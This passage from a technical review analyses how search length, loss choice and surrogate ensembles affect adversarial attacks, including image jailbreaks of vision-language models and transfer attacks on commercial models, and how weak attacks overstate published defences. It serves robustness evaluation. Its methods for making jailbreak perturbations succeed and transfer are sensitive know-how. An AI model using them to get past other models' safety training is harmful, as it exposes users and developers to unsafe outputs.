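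Real attacks can depart from this curve in at least two ways. Inputs differ in difficulty, so the easy ones break early and the hard ones keep breaking long after the search should have finished under the formula. Extrapolating from the early part of the curve then underestimates what a longer search would achieve. The attack may also have no visible effect at first. The three *SoundBreak* runs with 1,000 clips roughly fit a saturating exponential with a ceiling of 100%, but only if the curve starts after about 48,000 steps. An attacker who stopped at 40,000 might have seen no success and concluded that the attack didn't work.

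The theory of convex problems implies a slower approach to the ceiling than a saturating exponential does. Doubling the steps halves the remaining shortfall in the convex case, whereas in the exponential it squares the shortfall, measured as a fraction of the ceiling. With 10% left to gain, doubling the steps again would leave 5% in the convex case and 1% in the exponential. The difference matters most to an evaluator who wants to know how many successes a longer test would have added.

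### White-box attacks on vision-language models

An attacker can perturb a single image so that the attack on a vision-language model works with many different text prompts. The training examples are then the prompts, because they all share the same perturbed image.

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) compared two losses for this attack. The established loss rewards the model for continuing sentences that are already toxic. The paper's new loss also rewards it for producing toxic words after harmless phrases. The training sets were small. The established loss used 66 toxic sentences, and the new loss added 71 harmless phrases and 132 target words.

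Kim and colleagues ran the established attack for 5,000 steps. They ran their own for 5,000 steps on the model LLaVA-1.5 but only 4,000 on InstructBLIP. A pixel can go from zero to its bound in 32 steps, so both lengths are more than enough to reach it. The researchers also tested other lengths. The shorter run on InstructBLIP would make sense if success had levelled off or begun to fall by 4,000 steps, but the choice alone doesn't show which. If they chose the length using the same benchmarks that supply the final results, those results will slightly overstate the attack's success.

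Changing the loss had a large effect without any extra steps. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, GPT-4o judged these shares of the replies to be clear violations:

| Model | Clean image | Established loss | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.2% | 15.9% (5,000 steps) | 47.5% (5,000 steps) |
| InstructBLIP | 14.3% | 48.3% (5,000 steps) | 76.4% (4,000 steps) |

The new loss tripled the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 with the same number of steps, and did better on InstructBLIP with fewer steps. Because the new loss also adds training texts, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, though the texts were added only for the new loss. As in *SoundBreak*, the loss can matter more than a moderate change in the number of steps.

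### A gradient-free attack without steady improvement

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, published results for five step counts. Their attack doesn't compute gradients. At each step it makes two versions of the image, one with a random pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares their losses. It then moves each pixel value one step in the direction of the version with the better loss.

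They tested two kinds of random pattern, one drawn from a normal distribution and one in which every entry is +1 or −1. They used a smaller pattern size than usual in the first test. The table shows the share of replies that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, rated toxic in at least one of six ways. The prompts were 1,225 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations.

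| Steps | Normal pattern | +1/−1 pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 54.0% | 36.9% |
| 20,000 | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| 30,000 | 36.0% | 49.7% |
| 40,000 | 47.2% | 35.2% |

The first test had its best result at 10,000 steps and its worst at 30,000, the number of steps that gave the best result in the second test. Guan and colleagues describe toxicity in the first test as falling with more steps, but it was higher at 40,000 steps than at 5,000.

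The model in these tests was probably MiniGPT-4, because the 10,000-step result in the first test is within 0.1 points of that model's main result for nearly every type of toxicity. With a clean image, 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's replies were toxic, so several of the ten perturbed images were hardly more effective than no attack. The match also suggests that MiniGPT-4's main result comes from the best of the five lengths, although Guan and colleagues describe a budget of 50,000 forward computations.

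A second toxicity classifier gave the same ranking of lengths in the second test. In the first test, its figures for 5,000 steps are identical to Perspective's in all seven columns, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Why so many steps achieved so little

This is partly because each step of the gradient-free attack provides little information. A gradient gives the attacker a separate direction for each of the 150,528 values in a typical image, whereas a gradient-free step shows only which of two patterns is better.

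The cost is easy to estimate if the loss is roughly linear over one step. Let $g$ be the gradient, $d$ the number of values and $\alpha$ the step size. A white-box step that uses the sign of each entry improves the loss by $\alpha\|g\|_1$, the step size times the sum of the absolute entries. A gradient-free step improves it on average by about $\alpha\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|g\|_2$, which depends on the gradient's Euclidean length. If the entries of $g$ are spread like a normal distribution, then

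$$\frac{\text{white-box gain}}{\text{gradient-free gain}} \approx \sqrt{d} = \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388.$$

At that rate, 50,000 gradient-free steps achieve about as much as 129 white-box steps.

The attack also undoes its own progress, because each pixel moves in a nearly random direction at every step and its value follows something close to a random walk. If each step is one level on the pixel scale and the value can move freely between 0 and 255, the correlation between its current and earlier positions drops to about 37% after 13,000 steps and to about 10% after 30,000. By step 40,000, the image would retain little of what the search had found by step 10,000. The correlation would fall faster with a tighter size bound.

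This calculation predicts that the loss will improve for a while and then fluctuate. Guan and colleagues did find that it kept fluctuating within a limited range instead of falling steadily. Other methods average over many random patterns before each step, which takes more queries but gives a better direction. For this attack, averaging over more patterns per step might well have been a better use of queries than taking more steps.

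Even so, the results look surprisingly good for such a weak search. Guan and colleagues describe 50,000 steps as comparable in effect to 5,000 steps of an earlier white-box attack. On LLaVA, the perturbed images raised the share of toxic outputs from 9% to between 60% and 61%, whatever the bound on perturbation size, and images optimised on two other models did just as well. Because the result barely depends on the bound or on the model used in the search, it may have little to do with the search. Any noisy image might have a similar effect on LLaVA, which a control with random noise would test.

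The running times are consistent with the reported step counts. The gradient-free attack took ten times as many steps as the white-box attack. Each of its steps needs two forward computations, while a white-box step needs a forward and a backward computation, which together take about as long as three forward ones. The gradient-free attack should therefore take about 6.7 times as long (10 × 2 ÷ 3). Guan and colleagues report that it took 55 hours against the white-box attack's 9 on MiniGPT-4, 48 against 6 on LLaVA, and 22 against 3 on InstructBLIP, which gives ratios between 6 and 8. But it used only about half as much memory as the white-box attack on two of the models and three quarters as much on the third.

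### Noise, overfitting and the wrong loss

A success rate that peaks and then falls can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

One possible explanation for the peak in Guan and colleagues' results is noise, meaning differences between searches that are unrelated to their length. With 1,225 prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about 3 percentage points, so the fall from 49.7% to 35.2% reflects a real difference between the two images, but the extra 10,000 steps may not have caused it. The paper's error ranges, of up to 2.3 points, come from evaluating each image three times, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the search started again with other random patterns. If length had no effect, the best of the five results would still fall at one of the three middle lengths 60% of the time, and the table would appear to show a peak.

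Overfitting is a less likely explanation for these results, because the training loss would have kept improving, and it didn't. The training set was small enough to overfit, though. Guan and colleagues used the same collection of toxic sentences as Kim and colleagues, who count 66, so 30,000 steps at batch size 8 amount to more than 3,600 passes over it. Overfitting is more plausible for a white-box attack such as Kim and colleagues', because gradients let the search fit a few dozen texts closely. Measuring success on the training texts at each number of steps would help to settle whether overfitting occurred.

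The loss may also be a poor guide to success. In the attack on Whisper, the two are closely linked because the search raises the probability of the output that counts as a success. In Guan and colleagues' attack, the search raises the probability of certain toxic sentences, but the evaluation counts toxic replies to different prompts. Optimising the image can therefore lower the loss without producing more toxic replies.

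The choice of classifier used to judge the replies adds to the uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues gave InstructBLIP a clean image with the AdvBench requests, Perspective API flagged 1.2% of its replies and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 62.1%. With their attack, the figures rose to 43.5% and 83.6%. The increase was 42 percentage points with Perspective API and 22 with Llama Guard 3, so a curve of success against steps could level off at different points depending on the classifier.

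Even a well-chosen loss can change without a matching change in success, because an attack either succeeds or fails on each input. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, optimised shared audio segments that make Whisper translate French speech into English when it is set to transcribe. For almost every recording, the output was either entirely English or not English at all. Making the segment longer and louder raised the average probability of English from 43% to 98% by switching more recordings to English, not by making each transcript slightly more English. They varied the segment's strength and not the number of steps, but more steps could plausibly have the same effect.

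An attack's success rate can stay flat through most of the improvement in loss and then jump. Suppose a search raises the probability of the attacker's chosen output from 0.1% to 10% on every input. The average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but the success rate stays at zero if another output is still more likely for each input. A further rise to 60% reduces the loss by only 1.8 but brings the success rate to 100%.

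Late in a search, the attack's success rate can fall while its average loss improves, even on the training examples. This happens when the loss keeps falling on inputs that already fool the network, while a few borderline inputs stop fooling it. The decline looks like overfitting if the researcher measures only test success, but more data wouldn't necessarily fix it. Capping each example's loss, as Shafahi and colleagues did, would be a more direct remedy.

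### Where the gains fade

These attacks needed very different numbers of steps:

| Attack | Training examples | Steps used | Evidence on longer searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raina and colleagues, tiny and base Whisper | 2,864 recordings | 7,160 | More passes only helped; success reached 99% or more |
| Raina and colleagues, medium Whisper | 2,864 recordings | 114,560 | As above; success reached 97.8% or more |
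| Djanibekov and colleagues, LLaMA-Omni | None (per-input) | Up to 1,000 | 80% by 400–700 steps, 92% by 1,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, InstructBLIP | Fewer than 150 texts | 4,000 | Shorter run chosen than for LLaVA-1.5 |
| Guan and colleagues, probably MiniGPT-4 | About 66 texts | 5,000–40,000 | No consistent trend |

The per-input attack reached diminishing returns within several hundred steps, while the shared audio segments were optimised for thousands of steps or more. This difference is roughly as expected, since a shared perturbation has to work on many inputs at once and each batch pushes it in a slightly different direction. The number of steps needed also depends on the batch size, the step size, the loss and the quality of the gradient, so no single number can serve as a rule. An attacker can only find the point of diminishing returns by measuring success during the search.

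A curve of this kind also can't show the effect of using more data. If an attack on 66 texts levels off at 50%, having too few texts is only one possible cause. Measuring its effect requires a second curve with a different number of texts.

The attacker can produce that second curve without new data by repeating the search with half the texts, for the same number of steps and from several starting points. If 33 texts give the same curve as 66, doubling the set to 132 is unlikely to help much.

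## Attacks transferred to models the attacker cannot inspect

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the attack against a surrogate model but wants it to succeed on the target. Taking more steps may overfit the attack to the surrogate, much as many passes over a few training examples can overfit a model to those examples.

### When a step on the surrogate helps on the target

Suppose the attacker takes one small sign-based step of size $\alpha$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and $h$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same input. The target's loss then changes by approximately

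$$\alpha \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, h_i.$$

If the entries of the target's gradient $h$ have similar sizes and the surrogate's gradient agrees in sign on 55% of them, the step raises the target's loss by only 10% as much as a white-box step would, because the changes to the other 45% lower the loss. At 50% agreement the step leaves the target's loss unchanged, and below 50% it lowers the loss, undoing earlier progress.

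More steps therefore help as long as the surrogate's and target's gradients point in similar directions. A search might well follow directions that many models share at first and directions specific to the surrogate later, although this order isn't guaranteed. If it does, success on the target would rise, level off and perhaps fall.

Transfer attacks have another source of error besides optimisation error and estimation error over training examples, because the attacker optimises on a sample of models, often only one. Adding surrogate models can reduce this error if they resemble the target, but adding steps or training examples can't. Even a per-input attack can overfit to the surrogates.

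Using several surrogates at each step multiplies the number of gradient evaluations by the number of surrogates.

### Targeted transfer with longer searches

The best evidence for longer searches comes from targeted attacks on image classifiers. Researchers had considered these attacks very hard to transfer between models, but Zhao, Liu and Larson (*On Success and Simplicity*, 2020) pointed out that earlier studies had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer. They optimised a separate perturbation for each of 1,000 ImageNet-style images, running up to 300 steps and changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale.

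They also compared losses. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the surrogate gives the attacker's chosen label. The logit loss uses only that label's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The table shows the percentage of images that the target model classified as the chosen label.

| Surrogate → target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
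| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | Logit | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | Logit | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| ResNet50 → Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| ResNet50 → Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| VGG16 → ResNet50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
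| VGG16 → ResNet50 | Logit | 3.3 | 8.7 | 11.2 |

For attacks transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the 280 steps after the first 20 added 43 points with the logit loss and 16 with cross-entropy. The two losses were only 2 points apart after 20 steps, so a short test would have missed most of the difference between them. The step size was 2, which lets a pixel reach the bound in eight steps. Unlike in *SoundBreak*, even the short searches could therefore use the whole bound, so the later gains must come from better perturbations of the same size.

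Extra steps didn't make up for a poor surrogate. With the logit loss, 300 steps on VGG16 gave 13.2% success on DenseNet121, less than half the rate from 20 steps on ResNet50.

Targeted transfer also depended on varying the input. The attack randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so the search can't rely on a pattern that works only at one exact size and position. Targeted transfer stayed poor when Zhao and colleagues used only momentum or only gradient smoothing. The random resizing acts somewhat like extra training examples made from a single image.

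Zhao and colleagues explain the weakness of cross-entropy by its shrinking gradient. If $z_j$ is the score for label $j$, $p_j$ its probability and $t$ the chosen label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$-(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t} \nabla z_j\Big].$$

The factor $1-p_t$ approaches zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen label. But their attack divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the momentum, then uses only the sign of the result. Both operations remove the factor, so it should matter only when $p_t$ is so close to 1 that rounding errors distort the gradient. The bracket offers another possible reason. The logit loss only raises $z_t$, whereas cross-entropy also pushes down the labels that compete with the chosen one on the surrogate, and the target may have different competitors.

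Stopping early can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a test with several surrogate models, an older loss designed to counteract shrinking gradients had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% versus 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 steps (84.4% versus 87.7%).

Later work suggests that optimisation can achieve more than it did in the 300-step tests. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) tested three ways of fine-tuning a perturbation after the main attack. When a cross-entropy attack was transferred from DenseNet121 to VGG16, it succeeded 11.3% of the time without fine-tuning and 27.6%, 34.8% or 50.3% of the time with it, depending on the method. In Zhao and colleagues' test of the same pair, cross-entropy had gained almost nothing between 100 and 300 steps, so what the additional steps optimise seems to matter more than their number.

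Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports results at 300 steps. Its method needs two forward computations per step, while three of the methods it discusses need at least five.

### Longer searches compared with generators trained on extra data

Before Zhao and colleagues' study, the strongest targeted transfer attacks trained additional models. One, TTP, trains a generator network for each target label on a large image collection. The generator can then perturb any new image without further optimisation. The iterative attack with the logit loss needs no images other than the one under attack. Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks using either ResNet50 alone or four networks from the ResNet family as surrogates.

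| Bound | Attack | DenseNet121, one surrogate | VGG16, one surrogate | DenseNet121, four surrogates | VGG16, four surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Generator | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Iterative | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | Generator | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Iterative | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate and the larger bound, the generator did 4 to 6 points better than the iterative attack, so training on extra data had some benefit in that setting. Adding three surrogates raised the iterative attack by about 24 points and the generator by about 12, which put the iterative attack ahead. At the smaller bound, the iterative attack never did worse than the generator. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generator relies on drawing recognisable features of the chosen label, which requires a larger bound.

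The table shows that an attacker with no extra data can match one with a large image collection by searching for longer, at least when several surrogates are available. It compares whole methods, so it can't show what either method would gain from more data alone.

### Long searches against commercial models

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer searches in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They attacked commercial vision-language models using an ensemble of public CLIP models as surrogates. A CLIP model turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for matching images and texts. The attack perturbs one image until its embedding resembles that of another image or a text, in the hope that the commercial model will mistake one for the other.

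One experiment used photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. After 15,000 steps at a bound of 8, Grok 4.2 named the attacker's chosen person on 54.4% of the images, Qwen 3.6 Plus on 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick on 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22.2%. Each model failed to name the person actually shown on at least 84% of the images, so hiding an identity was much easier than substituting a particular one.

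The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of steps. Most of the improvement came within the first 10,000 steps, and going from 15,000 to 20,000 added at most 2 or 3 points on any model. The attack on Llama 4 Maverick kept improving throughout. The attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro peaked at 10,000 steps and then declined slightly, which the researchers attribute to the search overfitting to CLIP's embeddings.

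That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with 90 images, since each image accounts for 1.1 points. Suppose three images stopped working on Gemini after 10,000 steps and no others started working. If gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would go in the same direction 25% of the time. Commercial models can also give different answers to the same question. The levelling-off after 10,000 steps appears across models, so it is better supported than the decline on one of them.

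The bound on perturbation size mattered more than the last few thousand steps. Targeted success was near zero on every model at a bound of 4, and substantially higher at 16 than at 8. The researchers think strong transfer between models inherently requires a larger perturbation, which would mean that no number of steps could make up for a very small bound.

These results also support longer searches against current commercial systems. However, the best search length differed between targets and can't be determined from the loss on the surrogates, a limit that white-box attacks don't have. An evaluator could choose a length in advance by measuring success on a model that is neither a surrogate nor the final target.

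### Image jailbreaks that work only on the attacked models

Longer searches did not help image jailbreaks transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models, using images that each had to work with many text prompts.

Every attack on a single model succeeded on that model, typically within 500 steps, and also worked with prompts that the researchers hadn't used in the search. But these attacks had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. The researchers tried three collections of training texts and several starting images, but neither change improved transfer.

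The images generalised to new prompts but not to new models. They had overfitted to the models used to optimise them rather than to the training prompts, so a lack of training examples wasn't the main problem.

Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised images on three ensembles of eight models each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble in about as many steps as an attack on one model needed, but each step took roughly eight times as much compute because it computed gradients through eight models. No image jailbroke a model outside its ensemble, even when the optimisation ran for much longer.

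Transfer improved only when the models were near-copies of each other. When two models started from identical components and one was trained on additional data, an image optimised on the first partly worked on the second. It raised the second model's score for how harmful and helpful its replies were from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Images optimised on an ensemble of up to eight near-copies brought most of the remaining models close to the maximum score. One exception, a model trained in two stages instead of one, resisted even the images optimised on all eight.

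Using more surrogates helped only if they resembled the target closely enough. An attacker who picks surrogates at random may be drawing from a population that includes nothing like the target, in which case adding more doesn't help.

These jailbreaks failed to transfer, although the attacks on commercial models succeeded. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue that the successful attacks, which caused misrecognition, exploited visual representations that many models share. A jailbreak also has to influence how the language model responds, which may depend on details of how the developers connected the vision and language components and trained them.

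Attacks may also transfer worse when they aim for a more precise output, as *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes. An attacker on CIFAR10 chooses one of 10 labels, while an attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular five-word sentence chooses one of about $10^{26}$ sentences. Precision can't be the only obstacle, since any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacks in *SoundBreak*, and they still transferred poorly between audio-video models.

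### Constraining the image and changing the loss

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to prevent overfitting to a single surrogate by changing the search itself. Their method, UltraBreak, makes two changes:

- It restricts the image. The search moves, rotates and rescales the image at random and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This discourages fine patterns that only one model responds to.
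- It relaxes the loss. Earlier attacks rewarded the surrogate for producing one exact sequence of words. The new loss rewards outputs with a similar meaning, which gives the search more ways to succeed and makes the loss surface smoother.

The researchers removed each change in turn. The table gives success rates on 315 harmful requests from SafeBench. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL, and the last column averages four other models. All versions include extra text that steers the model towards complying.

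| Version | Surrogate | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only, no optimised image | 15.9% | 40.8% |
| Image without the restrictions | 89.8% | 52.0% |
| Image without the new loss | 72.4% | 55.8% |
| Full method | 81.6% | 71.8% |

Without the restrictions, the image was strongest on the surrogate but added only 11 points to what the text alone achieved on other models. The full method scored 8 points lower on the surrogate but added 31 points on the other models. This is what one would expect if the unrestricted search had overfitted. An attacker who tested only on the surrogate would have chosen the unrestricted version, which transferred less well.

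Neither change worked as well alone. With the restrictions but the old loss, attacks succeeded less often on both the surrogate and other models, which suggests that the restrictions make optimisation harder and the new loss compensates.

The models behind these averages differed widely. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 92.1% of requests without an optimised image and 88.3% with one, so the image did not help. GLM-4.1V complied with 46.0% of requests with no attack, 7.6% with the added text alone, and 66.0% with both text and image. Adding the image therefore raised compliance by 58 points over the text alone, but the whole attack raised it by only 20 points over no attack.

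Cui and colleagues compared the full method, which took 1,300 steps, with an older attack that optimised an image for 5,000 steps and then an image and a text together for another 2,000. The older attack succeeded on 97.8% of requests on the surrogate but on an average of 20.0% across five other models, half their rate with no attack. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the poor transfer to the extra steps, but more steps and higher success on the surrogate didn't guarantee better transfer.

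UltraBreak is consistent with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, who wrote that they did not rule out transferable attacks. Their ensembles used different models and the older kind of loss, and UltraBreak gets part of its effect from text. UltraBreak raised average success from 20% to 32% on three small commercial models, with a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones. This effect is much weaker than on the open models.

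### A generator trained on web images

Attackers can also scale up by using more data. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images. Given any target image, the generator outputs a perturbation that should make another picture look like the target to a vision-language model. Training needs no labels because each image serves as its own target. The surrogate model is a CLIP image encoder, and the perturbation bound is 16 on the pixel scale.

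After this first phase, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on a smaller dataset, with or without two auxiliary surrogates. They then tested whether image-text matching models paired the perturbed pictures with the attacker's goal, and averaged the share of correct matches in the top 1, 5 and 10 results. The best earlier attack is the highest-scoring of the six per-input methods they compared.

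| Target model | Best earlier attack | Generator | Generator with auxiliary surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.9% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input | 14.6% | 15.2% | 33.2% |

Without the two auxiliary surrogates, the generator beat the best earlier attack by 1 to 5 points. Adding them gained another 10 to 18 points. On a separate classification task, the generator reached 17.5% alone and 44.8% with the surrogates, compared with 24.8% for the best earlier attack. On these figures, web-scale data accounts for less of AnyAttack's advantage than the surrogates do.

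The first training phase did matter for the generator itself, since a generator trained from scratch on the smaller dataset performed much worse. But the first phase added 520,000 steps as well as more data, so this comparison, like many of those with shared perturbations, can't separate the two effects. To measure the value of 400 million images, the researchers would need to train another generator for 520,000 steps on, say, 4 million.

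The perturbations also had some effect on commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the goal's description as at least partly relevant to 31 of 100 perturbed pictures, and GPT-4o mini did so for 38. With the best earlier attack, the counts were 5 and 28. These are older models, and "partly relevant" is a generous criterion.

### A larger pool of surrogates

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) increased the number of models instead. They optimised one shared perturbation, with a bound of 12, to change CLIP encoders' image embeddings. Computing gradients through dozens of encoders at every step would take a lot of computation, so X-Transfer uses only some of its pool of encoders at each step. It favours those that the perturbation currently fools least, but still tries the others from time to time.

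The table shows how much the perturbation reduced the performance of models outside the pool, as a percentage of their performance on clean images. The first result is an average over nine CLIP encoders and eight image datasets. The other two are for vision-language models captioning MSCOCO photographs.

| Encoders in pool | Used per step | CLIP classification | BLIP2 captions | LLaVA captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
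| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 52.9% | 24.2% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 29.6% |

On CLIP classification, going from 1 to 16 encoders added 21 points, then doubling to 32 added 4 and doubling again to 64 added 2. On BLIP2, the returns hadn't clearly started to fall. On some tasks, adding encoders made little difference. For MiniGPT-4 answering questions about photographs taken by blind people, the effect stayed between 4% and 7% however many encoders were used.

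The pool of encoders is analogous to the training set, and the number of encoders used per step is analogous to the batch size. For a given number of steps, a larger pool doesn't require more gradient evaluations unless the attacker also uses more encoders per step. Pool size and encoders per step increased together in the table, but in a separate test with the pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the variety of models used over the whole search.

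With the pool of 16, Huang and colleagues' selection rule reached 69.2%, while choosing encoders at random reached 66.9%. Random choice therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over a single encoder, although Huang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to their rule.

They also optimised on other image collections and found that the choice of collection didn't affect transfer, so they concluded that the surrogate encoders are the primary factor. Like the earlier experiments with substitute photographs, this tested the kind of images, not their number. Still, it is consistent with the *AnyAttack* results, where adding surrogates helped more than training on web-scale data.

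X-Transfer's success with ensembles is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' failure because the attacks have different goals. X-Transfer only has to disrupt an image's embedding, and any wrong result counts. Its surrogates and most of its targets are also encoders trained for the same purpose, so a varied pool of surrogates is a reasonable sample of the target models.

### One-off costs and costs per attack

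The methods spend their compute at different times:

| Method | Paid once | Paid for each new image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, per-input attack | Nothing | 300 steps, about 3 seconds |
| Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, per-input attack | Nothing | 15,000 steps through an ensemble |
| Huang and colleagues, shared perturbation, pool of 16 | 0.3 to 8 GPU-days | Adding the perturbation |
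| Zhang, Ye and colleagues, generator | 520,000 training steps, then fine-tuning | One forward computation |

Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that their generator was faster and used less memory than earlier attacks when producing 1,000 perturbed images. That comparison covers only the last column. The first training phase used three GPUs with 600 images each per step, for a total of 936 million images, or a little over two passes through the collection. The method also adds each perturbation to five different pictures. If 600 is the number of images before this duplication, training took about 4.7 billion gradient evaluations through the surrogate.

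A per-input attack with 15,000 steps on one surrogate would match the generator's training compute after about 310,000 images, and one with 300 steps would match it after about 16 million. This comparison ignores the compute for the generator network itself and any difference in success rates. For a test of 1,000 images, the 15,000-step attack would take 0.3% of the generator's training compute. Training a generator makes sense for someone who expects to attack hundreds of thousands of images or more, or who needs each perturbation immediately.

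People can use shared perturbations without doing the one-off computation themselves. Huang and colleagues released a collection of finished ones, so anyone testing a model only has to run it on the perturbed images.

How many times an attacker can reuse an optimised attack also depends on how long it keeps working. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, an image optimised on a model after one pass of training had lost most of its effect after the model's third pass. The harmfulness score fell from 87.5% to about 40%, with a baseline of about 30%. Misrecognition attacks may last longer, but an evaluator who reuses old perturbations on an updated model could mistake their loss of effect for robustness.

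## Published defences retested with longer attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually attack their own network and report its robust accuracy. If they release the network, others can attack it again. The network stays the same while the attack gets stronger, which makes the retest a natural experiment. The attacks in this section are all per-input, so they don't allow a comparison between optimisation steps and dataset size. They do show how much stopping the search too early can overstate robust accuracy, and when a longer search makes no difference.

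### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 500 of those 800 have an adversarial example within the size bound. Its accuracy against the worst perturbations is 30%. An attack that finds adversarial examples for 200 of the 500 gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and one that finds them for 450 gives 35%. No attack can give a figure below 30%, so an attack that misses adversarial examples overstates robustness. When two attacks on the same inputs give different robust accuracies, the lower one is closer to the true value.

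A faulty implementation can make a longer attack look weaker than a shorter one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that many attack programs return the last perturbation instead of the best one. A search might find an adversarial example at step 50, move away from it by step 100, and report a failure. The fault affected projected gradient descent in the four most widely used Python libraries for these attacks.

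### Adversarial logit pairing

The clearest case of a search that stopped too early involves a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a classifier on clean images $x_i$ and perturbed copies $\tilde{x}_i$, and added a penalty when the two versions got different logits:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i;\theta) - f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta)\big\|^2.$$

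Here $J$ is the usual loss for training on clean and perturbed images, $f$ gives the logits, $m$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet, with targeted attacks and a bound of 16 on the pixel scale, the reported robust accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty.

Their attacks took at most 10 steps with a step size of at most 2, so a pixel value could move by no more than 20. The permitted range, from −16 to +16, is 32 wide. If the search starts from a random point, about 38% of pixel values cannot reach a given end of the range, even if every step moves towards it.

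Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code already reduced accuracy significantly. When they ran their own version of projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, robust accuracy fell to 0.6%.

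*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested another released network, fine-tuned on the smaller Tiny ImageNet dataset. It used three attacks of increasing strength on 1,000 test images.

| Test | Network | Steps | Step size | Starting points | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kannan and colleagues | ImageNet, unreleased | Up to 10 | Up to 2 | Not stated | 27.9% |
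| Engstrom and colleagues | ImageNet, released | Up to 1,000 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.6% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, released | 10 | 2 | 1 | 31.8% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, released | 400 | 4 | 1 | 10.0% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, released | 400 | 4 | 100 | 3.6% |

The first two rows aren't a direct before-and-after comparison. Kannan and colleagues accepted the retest result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks.

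The last three rows all use the same network. The first fall in accuracy, of 22 points, came from using 40 times as many steps and doubling the step size, so it can't be attributed to the extra steps alone. Engstrom and colleagues apparently changed only the number of steps in their test with the original code, but they don't give the resulting accuracy. Together, the two studies make it likely that the longer search mattered a lot, but they don't show exactly how much. The last fall, of 6 points, came from extra starting points alone and took 100 times the compute.

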